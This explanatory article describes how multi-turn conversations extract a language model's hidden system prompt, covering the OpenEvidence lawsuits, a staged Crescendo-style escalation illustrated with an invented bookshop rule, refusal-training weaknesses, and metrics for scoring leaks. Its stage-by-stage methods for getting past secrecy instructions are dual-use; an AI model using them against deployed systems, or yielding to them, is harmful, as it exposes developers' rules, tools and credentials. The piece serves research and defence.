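# How multi-turn conversations extract a language model's system prompt

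## What a system prompt is and why it is hard to keep secret

A system prompt is the written instructions that a developer places ahead of a conversation with a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Users normally do not see it. A bank's help desk and a children's tutor can run on the same model and differ mainly in this text. System prompt extraction means recovering all or part of the text from the model's replies, either word for word or in substance. The simplest attempt is a direct request for the instructions in a single message, which many models decline. Some of the same models disclose the text over several turns (a turn is one user message and the model's reply) when the user starts with harmless questions and moves towards disclosure in small steps.

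### One text, processed whole at every turn

A chat appears on screen as an exchange between two parties, but the model receives it as part of one sequence of text called the context, which is everything the model has to work from when it writes. Nayan, Ji and colleagues explain in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) that an application assembles the context from the system instructions, the conversation so far, the user's messages, and any documents or tool results it has fetched. Software joins these parts, with markers between them to show whether the developer, the user or the model wrote what follows. It then splits the text into tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes.

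Write S for the system prompt, u₁, u₂, u₃ for the user's messages and r₁, r₂, r₃ for the replies. Leaving documents and tools aside, the third reply comes about like this:

r₃ ~ P( · | S, u₁, r₁, u₂, r₂, u₃ )

The model draws its third reply from a probability distribution that depends on everything to the right of the bar. S is included at every turn because an ordinary chat model has no separate memory of the conversation, so the application sends the whole conversation again each time. Software often stores intermediate results to save computation, but this does not change what the reply depends on. The model's earlier replies are also included, so whatever a user obtained in the first turn, including a refusal, is part of the input to the third.

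OpenEvidence, an American company with a chatbot for doctors, gave an example in its *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), filed against a competitor. A shop's order-tracking service inserts a customer's order number into a sentence that the developer wrote in advance, and the model receives a single instruction to give the status of that order. This is the simplest way to combine the developer's text with the user's. Chat products usually keep the two under separate labels, and Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, describe system prompts as taking precedence over what users type. But the labels are themselves tokens in the same sequence, and how much weight the developer's text gets depends on how the model's makers trained it, so the precedence is a strong tendency but not a guarantee.

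### Secrecy that depends on behaviour

A system prompt is hard to keep secret because the model has to process its instructions to follow them, and the same process writes the reply. Developers have no setting that lets the model use a passage but makes it unable to repeat it. A system prompt also lacks its own permission check, like the one a database uses to decide who can see a record, which gives the same result however the request is worded.

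The developer can make disclosure unlikely. A model may refuse to reveal its system prompt because it was trained to refuse or because the system prompt contains an instruction to refuse. In both cases, the refusal is generated text whose probability depends on the context, and the user writes a good part of that context.

The developer also cannot easily restrict what users type. OpenEvidence conceded in its complaint that a chatbot has to respond to natural language whatever the input, and it traced the vulnerability to this requirement. A medical assistant that accepted only approved phrases would leak less but would be of little use to a doctor. Nayan and colleagues design their defence on the assumption that the model itself is prone to leaks, and they trust the gateway in front of it and the storage and delivery of the prompt instead. They claim only to reduce measured leakage and offer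 no proof that nothing got out.

Refusals can also only protect a prompt so far, because a model reveals something about a rule by following it. If a shop's chatbot changes the subject every time a customer names a rival brand, the customer can guess the instruction without seeing it. Nayan and colleagues count a reconstruction with equivalent meaning as a leak, as well as a verbatim copy, so by their definition a model can leak its prompt without quoting any of it.

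### What the prompt holds and what a leak can cost

Most of a system prompt consists of instructions on how the model should behave. Neumann and colleagues list guidelines, "personality" and guardrails. They based their study on 1,309 real-world system prompts and on user studies, according to *Understanding the secret commands behind AI* (2026), an article from their research centre, RC Trust. In *Claude's System Prompt*, Breunig (2025) adds to this list definitions of the tools the model may call and background facts missing from its training data. The prompt can also include details about the user, such as the town and local time in a prompt from Snapchat's chatbot that circulated in 2023.

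System prompts vary widely in length. Breunig counted 16,739 words in the prompt of Anthropic's Claude in May 2025, compared with 2,218 for OpenAI's o4-mini in ChatGPT. Some developers also put credentials in the prompt, such as an API key, which is a password that one program uses to call another.

The harm to a developer depends on which of these contents gets out. OpenEvidence made the strongest claim for the commercial value of the instructions, calling its system prompt one of its crown jewels and describing such prompts as the product of work on market needs, user behaviour and gaps left by competitors. Breunig, who had no stake in the lawsuit, gives this claim some support by describing the instructions as accruing over time and improving through user feedback and design. But OpenEvidence overstated its case when it told the court that the prompt represents the model's "underlying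 algorithms". The prompt is text that steers a model, and leaking it does not reveal the model's trained parameters. OpenEvidence also credited its product's edge to a constant supply of new medical research, and pointed to content partnerships with publishers such as the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A copy of the prompt would give a rival neither the research nor the partnerships. It would save the rival some trial and error, though the value of that probably varies widely between products.

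A leaked prompt also reveals the application's rules. Nayan and colleagues warn that exposure can reveal how the developer built the application, weaken its safety controls and enable targeted follow-on attacks. Someone who has the prompt can look for cases the exact wording of a rule doesn't cover, and can learn from the tool descriptions what the application can do. For an assistant that can issue refunds or change records, this seems more serious than imitation. Leaked credentials are the worst case, because an outsider can use a working key immediately, without further help from the model. This is also the easiest harm to avoid, because developers can keep keys out of the prompt.

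Some leaks mainly embarrass the developer, and the public may benefit from them. The Greek news site in.gr, in *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»*, reported that the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, contained a rule against relying on Musk's opinions when a user asks for the model's own view on certain political questions. Users have an obvious interest in knowing about such a rule. RC Trust reports that in a study by Neumann and colleagues, 89 percent of participants wanted more transparency about system prompts and 79 percent wanted some form of control over them.

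### Extraction, prompt injection and jailbreaking

Nayan and colleagues distinguish prompt injection, jailbreaking and extraction by the attacker's goal, though writers often use the terms interchangeably. Prompt injection is an attempt to override the application's instructions. Jailbreaking is an attempt to get past the limits on a model's behaviour, such as its training against helping with weapons. Extraction is an attempt to obtain the hidden instructions themselves.

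Overriding a system prompt, breaching a model's limits, and extracting the prompt can each happen without the others. A user who gets a translation service to write limericks has overridden its instructions without learning their text. A user can obtain forbidden chemistry information from a model that has no system prompt. And if the developer never asked for secrecy, a user may extract the instructions just by asking for them, without overriding anything or breaching any limit.

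The confusion between prompt extraction and prompt injection goes back to early work by Perez and Ribeiro, cited by Nayan and colleagues, which studied prompt leaking as one objective of prompt injection. Lawyers and journalists have kept this broader usage, and OpenEvidence called every attempt to extract its system prompt "prompt injection". The techniques overlap, since an injected instruction can be used to extract a prompt. But Nayan and colleagues caution that success on one objective does not establish success on another, so a model's record against jailbreaks is weak evidence of how well it protects its prompt.

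### Leaks outside the laboratory

By 2023, users were circulating the system prompts of well-known products. Rickard collected several in a blog post, including those of Snapchat's My AI, the search service Perplexity, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant for programmers. Two of these leaked prompts included secrecy instructions. The Bing prompt gave the chatbot the internal name Sydney and instructed it not to disclose that name. The Copilot prompt instructed the model to decline if a user asked for its rules, on the grounds that they were confidential and permanent.

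An instruction to refuse therefore does not guarantee that a prompt stays secret. Rickard mentions only that users found workarounds, so it is unclear whether they extracted any of these prompts in one message or over several turns. The list includes only successes, so it cannot be used to estimate how often the refusals held. The leaked texts may also be inaccurate, because a language model can make up plausible instructions that it never received.

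The best-known collection of more recent prompts is by Ásgeir Thor Johnson, who, according to in.gr, describes himself as a random guy from Iceland with a hobby of playing with AI. It includes prompts from some of the best-resourced AI developers in the world. Johnson obtained the Claude prompt that Breunig measured in May 2025. A year later, Kevin Schaul featured the collection in *See the hidden rules behind AI*, an interactive piece for the *Washington Post*. According to in.gr, which retold the story in Greek, Johnson persuaded the most popular chatbots to reveal their rules, which ran from 2,300 to 27,000 words per chatbot.

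Not every rule in the coverage was secret. One forbade OpenAI's coding assistant Codex to mention goblins, trolls, raccoons and similar creatures unless the user's question called for it. Random Chaos' *OpenAI's Codex system prompt bans GPT-5.5 from mentioning goblins*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, traces that rule to a file in OpenAI's public code repository. Prompts can also leak by accident, without any conversation. In October 2026, Infobae's *Un fallo expuso instrucciones secretas del chatbot de WhatsApp* relayed a Wired report that a privacy firm had found about 100 blocks of instructions for WhatsApp's support chatbot in the source code of some 80 public help pages.

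### The OpenEvidence lawsuits

In February 2025, OpenEvidence sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, and one of its co-founders in a Massachusetts federal court, alleging an attempt to steal its system prompt. According to the complaint, the co-founder opened an account with the professional identification number of a medical professional in Florida and sent dozens of messages aimed at extracting the prompt. Several of the messages that OpenEvidence quoted began with a routine medical question and then asked for the prompt. Others disguised the request with altered spelling or medical wording. OpenEvidence acknowledged that the full scope of what Pathway had obtained was unclear, and the complaint does not establish that the prompt was revealed.

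The trade-secret claim drew the most interest from lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025). The law firm Troutman (2025) asked whether details that a model freely provides can still qualify as a trade secret. Pathway argued that they could not. In its motion to dismiss, summarised in JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*, it contended that OpenEvidence had not alleged access to any nonpublic information and that prompting a public interface is lawful reverse engineering. OpenEvidence had tried to counter this kind of argument in its complaint. It compared testing a competitor's chatbot to buying a bottle of soda and tasting it, and extracting the prompt to impersonating a trusted vendor to get the recipe. That comparison relies largely on the alleged false identity, so it would be weaker against someone who signed up honestly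 and just asked for the prompt.

No court settled the question in these cases. In June 2025, OpenEvidence filed similar suits against Veracity Health and Doximity, which runs its own AI tools for doctors. Doximity then bought Pathway, and in October 2025 OpenEvidence withdrew the Pathway suit without prejudice, which left it free to press the same allegations in the Doximity case (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). It settled with Veracity the same month (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025).

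Doximity denied the allegations and countersued for defamation, false advertising and unfair business practices. OpenEvidence later dropped the trade-secret claim and relied on computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment, according to *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解* (何, 2026). In January 2026 the judge allowed both sides' claims to proceed. On 15 October 2026 OpenEvidence, Doximity and Pathway told the court that they had a settlement in principle (Manganis, *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle*, 2026). A day later, the parties asked for permanent dismissal of all claims and counterclaims (何, 2026).

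## How an escalating conversation is built, stage by stage

Several of the messages in the OpenEvidence complaint combined a routine medical question with the request for the system prompt. An escalating conversation separates the two with small steps over several turns. This gradual method comes from Crescendo, a jailbreak that Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) tested on the leading chatbots of the time in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. A Crescendo conversation opens with a general question, and each later message builds on the model's last reply until the model writes something it would have refused to write at the start. On 50 harmful tasks, an automated version succeeded in 56.2 percent of runs against GPT-4 and 82.6 percent against Gemini Pro. The best rival techniques reached 40.0 percent against GPT-4 and 42.4 percent against Gemini Pro.

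Those models are old, and the attacks aimed to elicit harmful text, but the method also applies to extraction. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) drew on it in *Just Ask* to build a software agent that extracts system prompts.

An escalating conversation aimed at a system prompt can have four stages: the attacker sets up a harmless context, gives the model a secondary task, draws out its reasoning, and asks for the hidden text. Researchers have mostly tested these stages separately, and often to elicit harmful content rather than system prompts, so the evidence is better for each stage than for the sequence. Real conversations also skip or mix stages.

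### How each reply becomes input

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a benchmark for multi-turn jailbreaks, write the reply at turn t as

r_t = M(q_t | H_(t-1))

M is the model, q_t is the user's new message, and H_(t-1) is the history, meaning all the messages and replies before turn t. Once the model has replied, the new pair joins the history:

H_t = H_(t-1) ∪ {(q_t, r_t)}

This is a general version of the earlier expression for the third reply, with the system prompt left out.

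By the fourth turn, the history holds three user messages and three replies. Replies are usually longer than questions, so the model has written most of the conversation that its next reply depends on. The user influenced those replies by choosing the questions, which requires no special access to the model.

In the formula, the reply depends on both q_t and H_(t-1), but a filter that checks one message at a time scores only q_t. Two users could therefore send the same fourth message and get the same score, even though the reply to one would be harmless and the reply to the other would disclose a rule. Nayan and colleagues describe a detector of this kind, which gives each query a risk score between 0 and 1. They consider it efficient against naive single-turn attempts but limited against a user who adapts over several turns.

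The history can also omit part of what the user did. Many chat interfaces let a user edit and resend a message, which removes the old message and its reply from the model's input. Russinovich and colleagues did this when a model rejected a question, and their automated version can backtrack up to ten times. The model may therefore receive a history with no refusals even after it has refused several times.

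### An invented bookshop

Everything in this example is invented: the shop, its system prompt, the secret rule, the user's messages and the replies.

An online bookshop runs an assistant with five instructions in its system prompt. The first four are to help the shop's customers, keep answers short and friendly, recommend only books in stock, and tell customers that they have 30 days to return a book and need a receipt. Under the fifth, a customer without a receipt gets store credit if the book cost less than £20 and the customer has objected twice, and the assistant must not reveal this rule or any of its other instructions. The shop keeps the rule secret because anyone who knew it could claim credit for a cheap book bought elsewhere.

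A user asks directly for the instructions and gets a refusal. The user then starts a new conversation.

| Turn (all invented) | What the user does | What the reply adds to the history | What the user now knows of the secret rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Harmless context | Asks how returns work | The 30-day limit and the need for a receipt | Nothing |
| 2. Secondary task | Asks for a one-page guide to returns that also covers less common cases | A table of cases, in which a lost receipt sometimes leads to store credit | An exception exists, and it leads to store credit |
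| 3. Elicited reasoning | Asks how the assistant tells those cases apart | An explanation that price matters, and so does whether the customer has objected before | Both conditions, but not the price limit or the number of objections |
| 4. Request for the hidden text | Asks the assistant to complete that row in full | The rule, close to its wording in the system prompt | The whole rule |

A successful extraction needs these replies. A real assistant could have ended the attempt at turn 2, 3 or 4. Any of the first three messages could have come from an honest customer.

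### Two weaknesses in refusal training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why a model that refuses a request in one form will grant it in another: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise because developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and stay within safety limits. An attacker can write a message that makes these aims conflict. In a test by Wei and colleagues on 32 harmful requests, GPT-4 answered 22 percent (about seven) when told to open its reply with an agreeable phrase, and 6 percent (about two) when told to open with a neutral greeting. These numbers are small, and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered none in either condition. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model follows the harmless instruction about the opening, and that a sudden refusal after an agreeable start would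 be unlikely in its training text.

Mismatched generalisation arises because refusal training covers a narrower range of text than the rest of a model's training, so a model may be able to carry out a request in a form it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues tested this with Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. When they sent encoded requests and asked for encoded answers, GPT-4 complied with 34 percent. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a less capable model, complied with 3 percent, mostly because it could not follow the encoded text.

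Exploiting both weaknesses together can succeed more often than exploiting either alone. On GPT-4, three techniques that separately succeeded on 22, 25 and 34 percent of the requests succeeded on 56 percent when combined. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation with compound attacks, on the hypothesis that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together. An escalating conversation also combines techniques, over several turns, but Wei and colleagues left the effect of multiple rounds as an open question. They had no access to the training of GPT-4 or Claude, so they could confirm their account only indirectly.

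Zheng and colleagues apply the same account to system prompts. They sort extraction techniques into structural ones, which use unfamiliar forms and exploit mismatched generalisation, and persuasive ones, which exploit competing objectives. For a system prompt, helpfulness often competes only with the developer's instruction to keep the text secret.

### Harmless context

The user opens with ordinary questions, which the model answers helpfully. According to Zhang and colleagues, these early turns can establish a benign framing, collect related information and encourage the model to cooperate. By the time the user moves on, the conversation has a topic and a tone, and a refusal would break the model's pattern of answering every question.

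Russinovich and colleagues measured the effect of one opening turn on LLaMA-2 70b, an open model from Meta. They wanted the model to write a paragraph containing a swear word. The model had a 36.2 percent chance of complying when asked only about the history of that word, and a 99.99 percent chance when a broader question about the history of swearing came first. They estimated these chances from how likely the reply was to begin with a word typical of compliance or of refusal. This was a single conversation with a mild target, so it doesn't show how much an opening turn usually matters.

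Russinovich and colleagues compare the method to the foot-in-the-door technique in psychology, where people who grant a small request become more likely to grant a larger one. The comparison describes the behaviour well, but they attribute the effect to language models' tendency to follow patterns and give weight to recent text, especially text the models generated themselves. That tendency is enough to explain the behaviour without a human wish for consistency.

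The user can also reuse the model's vocabulary. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026), which studies the leakage of training data, does this mechanically by ending each message, from the second turn on, with the first three words in the model's last reply that have at least four letters. A person would be more selective. In the bookshop, once the assistant has mentioned "store credit", the user can ask about it without appearing to know anything secret.

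The opening message is harmless, so a check on it finds nothing, and a bookshop can't block questions about returns without making its assistant much less useful. Defences that work well against single messages can therefore do much worse against conversations. One such defence, circuit breakers, acts on a model's internal representations and had held a range of single-turn attacks to an average success rate of 3.8 percent. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that automated Crescendo attacks on the same defence were scored as successful in 54.2 percent of runs. Part of that gap may be due to the extra chances each run gave the attack, with ten turns and ten steps back allowed. The language model that scored the replies also did not always apply the researchers' definition of success.

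This stage commonly fails when the model mentions in an early reply that the subject is sensitive. Russinovich and colleagues took the model's last answer before the final request and added it to the conversation history one sentence at a time. The model became more likely to comply as the related text accumulated, except where a sentence included a reminder that the word was controversial. If the bookshop's assistant had said in its first reply that some return rules were confidential, that statement would have been part of the input at every later turn.

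Many models disclose their instructions without such preparation. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, 33 of 41 did so after a single request to describe them.

### The secondary task

A secondary task is an extra job that would disclose hidden text if completed. The user asks for a summary, table, translation or documentation that draws on part of the system prompt. The bookshop user asks for a guide that covers unusual cases and never asks for a secret, but the assistant needs the secret rule to fill in the row for lost receipts correctly.

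A direct request mentions the system prompt and has no other purpose, so model makers can collect many variants of it and train a model to decline them all. A request for a guide is an ordinary task and may not mention the instructions at all. Nearly every similar request in the training data would have had a helpful answer, so the model has been trained extensively to write guides but rarely to refuse. This is known as mismatched generalisation.

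Competing objectives add to the problem, because refusing the whole guide would be unhelpful and leaving a row blank would make it look unfinished. The table format probably matters too, since refusals are usually a sentence or two of apology, which has no obvious place in a table cell. Wei and colleagues list unusual output formats among the cases that refusal training may fail to cover.

They also tested a crude variant of the secondary task, which places a forbidden request among many unrelated ones. GPT-4 answered 44 percent of the harmful requests in this form, and Claude v1.3 answered 47 percent. When the requests stood alone, GPT-4 answered 3 percent and Claude v1.3 answered none.

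Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, tried something similar on system prompts by placing the request for the text between harmless questions in a single message. Depending on the collection of prompts, this recovered a close match in 87 to 99 percent of attempts on GPT-4 and in 29 to 63 percent on the newer GPT-4.1. It is a weak form of the technique because the request itself stays explicit.

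Translation comes closer to a true secondary task. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, gave 363 models a system prompt with a random 16-character code and an order to protect it. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to get each model to output the code. It succeeded with 296 of them and with four models released later. Of these 300 successes, 170 involved a language other than English, either because the model was asked to translate or paraphrase into it or because the message was written in it. The system prompt had expressly forbidden disclosure through translation, so forbidding disclosure through a specific type of task did not reliably protect the code.

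The figure of 170 does not show that translation works better than other tasks. The researchers tried it first and stopped testing each model once it revealed the code, so they tried later techniques only on the remaining models. Most of the attempts were also single-turn. A secondary task can work without any earlier conversation, but earlier turns provide a reason for the task. For example, a guide to returns is a natural request after a question about returns.

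Filters have trouble with messages like these because the messages don't openly override anything. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that DataSentinel, a leading detector of prompt injection, flagged only 38.3 percent of a varied set of extraction queries. The paper's explanation is that the detector looks for instructions that hijack the application, and extraction queries often contain none.

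Once the model has started writing the guide, the conversation history contains a partial draft in the model's own words. The draft already treats exceptions to the returns policy as part of the guide, and the user can ask for corrections or missing details in later messages.

The stage often fails on models that strongly weight a secrecy instruction. When Das and colleagues added such an instruction, success fell to zero on GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, but only to between 65 and 75 percent on Gemma-2, a much smaller open model from Google. For each collection of prompts, they report the same figure for all three attack types, so the result is weak evidence about secondary tasks in particular. The model can also complete the task without using the hidden text. The bookshop's assistant might write a guide from the public policy alone, or fill the row for lost receipts with an invented rule, and the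 user would find the invented rule harder to notice.

### Elicited reasoning

In the third stage, the user asks how the model applies its rules. Suppose a hidden rule says that if A and B hold, the assistant should do C. The model can't accurately explain why one customer got C without mentioning A and B, or why another didn't without identifying the missing condition. After two or three such answers, the conversation history contains the substance of the rule, although the model hasn't quoted any of it. This already counts as a leak under the definition Nayan and colleagues use.

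Competing objectives seem the better explanation here. When a shop refuses a return, the customer can fairly expect a reason, and a good assistant gives one. But an instruction to keep the rule secret requires the assistant to withhold the reason or make it vague. Zheng and colleagues call questions about a model's own instructions "introspection" and class them as persuasive. Their agent used this technique more than any other in successful extractions.

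The agent mostly recovered descriptions of system prompts. Only 2 percent of the results were verbatim, 29 percent were detailed accounts with specific rules, and 68 percent gave little beyond the model's identity and generic guidelines. Zheng and colleagues suggest that training leads models to describe their behaviour rather than quote their instructions. If so, a model can reveal what a rule does without revealing its exact wording.

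The weak descriptions also show how this stage tends to fail. Saying that an assistant tries to be helpful and avoid harm would fit almost any chatbot, so it is poor evidence of what a particular system prompt contains. Models can also be wrong about themselves. In the same tests, 11 of the 41 named the wrong developer as their own. The bookshop's assistant might explain that its decision depends on the book's condition, which would be plausible but false, and the user couldn't tell from the reply.

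Das and colleagues gave the model step-by-step instructions that ended with printing the system prompt. On Llama-3, this recovered a close match in 93 to 99 percent of attempts. The technique sounds like elicited reasoning, but the steps told the model how to produce the text and did not ask it to explain how it applied its rules. The result is therefore stronger evidence for structured requests than for this stage.

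On its own, a question about reasons looks like a customer complaint, so a filter that flagged it would also flag many real complaints. If the model answers, the user learns that the rule exists and that the assistant will discuss it. The question is also risky for the user because it brings up the subject of rules, and the model may reply that its instructions are confidential. That kind of reminder reduced compliance in the LLaMA-2 experiment.

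### The request for the hidden text

The last message asks for whatever is still missing, whereas a direct request at the start would have asked for the whole system prompt. By this point, the model's earlier replies may contain much of the prompt, so the user can ask the model to complete or state more exactly what the conversation has already covered.

The phrasing of the final request can decide whether the model complies. In the LLaMA-2 conversation, that request referred to the swear word only with a pronoun. The chance of compliance was 99.9 percent with both earlier turns in place and 17.3 percent without the opening turn. When Russinovich and colleagues kept both turns but identified the word in the final request, the chance dropped below 1 percent, even though the two versions asked for the same thing in context.

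Checking only the final message therefore reveals little when the request only refers back to earlier text. The bookshop user asks the assistant to complete a row in a table, and nobody could tell what that row contains without the conversation history. A message that openly names the system prompt is much easier to catch, and models most often learn to refuse messages of that kind. Users who drop the indirect phrasing at this point lose much of what they gained in the earlier turns.

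After a refusal, the user can edit the message and send it again, or press the model to reconsider. *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions* (Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack of the second kind, which exploited sycophancy, a model's tendency to give way to the user, and raised the average success rate from 17.7 to 86.2 percent.

The user may not need the last answer. If the bookshop's assistant refuses at turn 4, the user still knows that a lost receipt can lead to store credit, that the price matters and that objecting again helps. A customer with a cheap book can use this information without learning the £20 limit.

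## How a leak is scored, and which models need several turns

After turn 3, the bookshop user knew that store credit depended on the price and on earlier objections, but not what the price limit was. Only some measures would count that as a leak, so the choice of measure affects which models seem to leak their prompts at once and which seem to need an escalating conversation.

### Matching the wording

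Exact match is the strictest measure. *PLeak* (Hui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that searches for messages that make a model repeat its system prompt. The paper counts an exact match only when the recovered text is identical to the prompt, ignoring punctuation. A substring match allows other words before or after the prompt, but the whole prompt must appear unbroken.

An experiment's result can depend on whether leaks are scored by substring match or exact match. Hui and colleagues took a set of handwritten messages from earlier research and tried them on OPT, an open model from Meta, with prompts that gave the chatbot a role to play. The messages succeeded in 57.9 percent of cases by substring match and in none by exact match, because every response that contained the prompt also contained other text.

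Researchers also use the term "exact match" for different tests. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) counts a guess as an exact match if it contains every sentence of the prompt word for word, even if it adds a polite opening or puts the sentences in a numbered list. Das and colleagues require identical text with nothing added, so exact-match figures from the two papers are not comparable.

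Exact match and substring match don't count a paraphrase or translation as a leak, and one changed word in a long prompt is enough to fail both. Das and colleagues found that, on three smaller open models, scores on both measures were lower for longer prompts, while Rouge-L and semantic similarity, which give partial credit, stayed high.

### The share recovered in order

Rouge-L recall gives partial credit. It takes the longest series of words that the prompt and the reply have in common in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the prompt:

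recall = (words in the longest common series) / (words in the prompt)

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito count a prompt as approximately extracted when recall reaches 90 percent, a much looser standard than their exact match. Scoring the same guesses both ways, they recovered 14.4 percent of 153 role prompts exactly and 76.5 percent approximately from Llama-2-chat-7B, a small open model.

Suppose the bookshop's whole system prompt were this 19-word rule: "Give store credit without a receipt if the book cost less than £20 and the customer has objected twice." Four invented replies would score as follows.

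| Reply | Exact match | Substring match | Rouge-L recall | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule, word for word | Yes | Yes | 100% | The rule |
| "Sure, here is the rule:" and then the rule | No | Yes | 100% | The rule |
| The rule with £50 in place of £20 | No | No | 95% | A wrong price limit |
| "Shoppers who complain two times get a voucher for any title under £20, even with no proof of purchase." | No | No | 11% | The rule in other words |

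The reply with the wrong limit passes the 90 percent cut-off, and the accurate paraphrase falls far below it. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. The target sentence told an agent to open a user's calendar and summarise the upcoming events. A version that told the agent to refuse each step scored 84 out of 100 on Rouge-L, while a reworded version that kept the task scored 27.

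Recall also doesn't penalize long replies, and a long enough reply will contain "the", "if" and "and" in the right order by chance. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025), a security test of the models inside AI agents, therefore also computes precision, which divides the length of the same common series by the length of the reply. It then uses the lower of the two values. This lowers the score of padded replies, but also of replies with harmless additions. The second reply in the table contains the whole 19-word rule but is 24 words long, so its precision is 79 percent and it would miss a 90 percent cut-off.

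### Closeness of meaning

Semantic similarity is meant to catch paraphrases. A separate model, called an embedding model, turns each text into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The score for texts A and B, with lists a and b, is the cosine of the angle between them:

sim(A, B) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It runs from −1 to 1, and texts with similar meanings score close to 1. The paraphrase about vouchers should score far higher on it than on Rouge-L. Das and colleagues count an extraction as successful at 0.9 or above, which is what "close match" meant in their GPT-4 and Llama-3 results in the previous section.

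But two texts can score high just because they share a subject. One of Li and colleagues' prompts set up a warehouse stock-control assistant with three tools, a reordering procedure and a report format. A nearly full reconstruction of this prompt scored 85.2 out of 100. Another method produced only a blank report form, with a note that the model lacked the information to give the requested text, and scored 82.9. The form revealed the report format but none of the reordering procedure. Li and colleagues therefore add their own measure, the share of the prompt's key terms that the extraction recovers. On this measure, the reconstruction scored 100 and the blank form 43.

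Low semantic similarity scores also have to be interpreted carefully, because texts with little in common rarely score zero. When Nayan and colleagues tested their defence against PLeak, exact and substring match never rose above 2 percent, but semantic similarity ranged from 0.08 to 0.33 across the collections of prompts. In the tests by Li and colleagues, one method recovered only 0.3 percent of the key terms from chatbots but averaged 41 out of 100 on similarity. Another scored 74 on an agent that operates a phone, without recovering any key terms. A score of 0.7 is therefore weak evidence of a leak unless the researchers report what unrelated or generic text scores with the same embedding model.

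The choice of measure can change which attack looks better. Li and colleagues compared direct requests with their own method, which refines its questions step by step, on 150 prompts given to GPT-4o. Direct requests scored slightly higher on Rouge-L (18.3 against 16.5) but much lower on semantic similarity (49.8 against 75.1).

A language model can also judge the result. *PSM* (2025), a paper on making system prompts less prone to leak, counts a leak if Rouge-L recall reaches 90 percent or if a judge model finds that the extraction paraphrases the original. The judge would probably accept the sentence about vouchers. But it is instructed to give a zero when the extraction does not fully preserve the prompt's meaning, so an extraction that revealed everything except the £20 limit could score zero.

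Li and colleagues also tested whether the stolen text is useful. They compared the model's answers to ordinary questions under the original and extracted prompts. They also added extracted prompts to a prompt injection attack, which raised its success rate from 13.3 to 76.7 percent. This second result is hard to interpret because adding the output of the method that recovered almost no key terms still raised the rate to 40.7 percent. The injected message was also worded differently when it included an extracted prompt, which may account for part of the gain.

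A planted secret avoids most of these problems. Serpa and colleagues planted a random code that either appeared in a reply or did not, so their count of leaking models is easy to interpret. However, the count doesn't measure how much of an ordinary prompt those models would disclose.

### Agreement between repeated extractions

All of these measures require the true prompt, or at least a planted part of it. Someone attacking a real product has neither and, as Hui and colleagues point out, will not know when an extraction has succeeded. The usual substitute is to extract the prompt several times in different ways and compare the results, which should match if the model is copying a fixed text and vary if it is inventing instructions.

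Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito tested this idea on prompts they knew. They trained a small model on 16,000 extractions to estimate how much of a prompt each extraction contained, based on how well the extractions of that prompt agreed. When the estimate was at least 90 percent, the guessed prompt was correct more than nine times in ten on five language models and about eight times in ten on a sixth, Alpaca-7B. This is good evidence that agreement between extractions can identify word-for-word copies of a prompt.

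It worked less clearly on a real product. In March 2024 Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito extracted the prompt of Claude 3 Sonnet using several languages. The results agreed with one another, but all lacked three sentences from the version Anthropic had published nine days earlier and included one sentence that was not in it. They suggest that Anthropic had changed the prompt in the meantime. That is plausible, but a model that always left out the same sentences would have produced the same result.

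Agreement between two answers is weaker evidence of a leak when the model describes its instructions instead of copying them. Zheng and colleagues illustrate their scoring with two accounts that an imaginary assistant gives of its instructions. Both mention helpfulness, safety, honesty and refusing harmful or illegal requests. The researchers give the pair a similarity of 0.891 and call this a successful extraction with high confidence. But chatbots from two different companies could easily give accounts that are just as similar.

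### The survey of 41 models

In January 2026, Zheng and colleagues ran the largest comparison of how many turns different models need. They allowed their extraction agent, JustAsk, up to 20 attempts on each of 41 commercial models and judged success by how well the results agreed. For each model, they averaged two similarity scores, one between repeated uses of the same technique and one between different techniques. An average of at least 0.70 counted as success, and all 41 models reached it.

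Closed models, which outsiders can use only through a company's service, took an average of 4.8 turns to leak their system prompts. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, took 2.4, and fine-tunes, which are modified versions of existing models, took 1.3. Eight models needed several turns, and the other 33 leaked their prompts after a single question.

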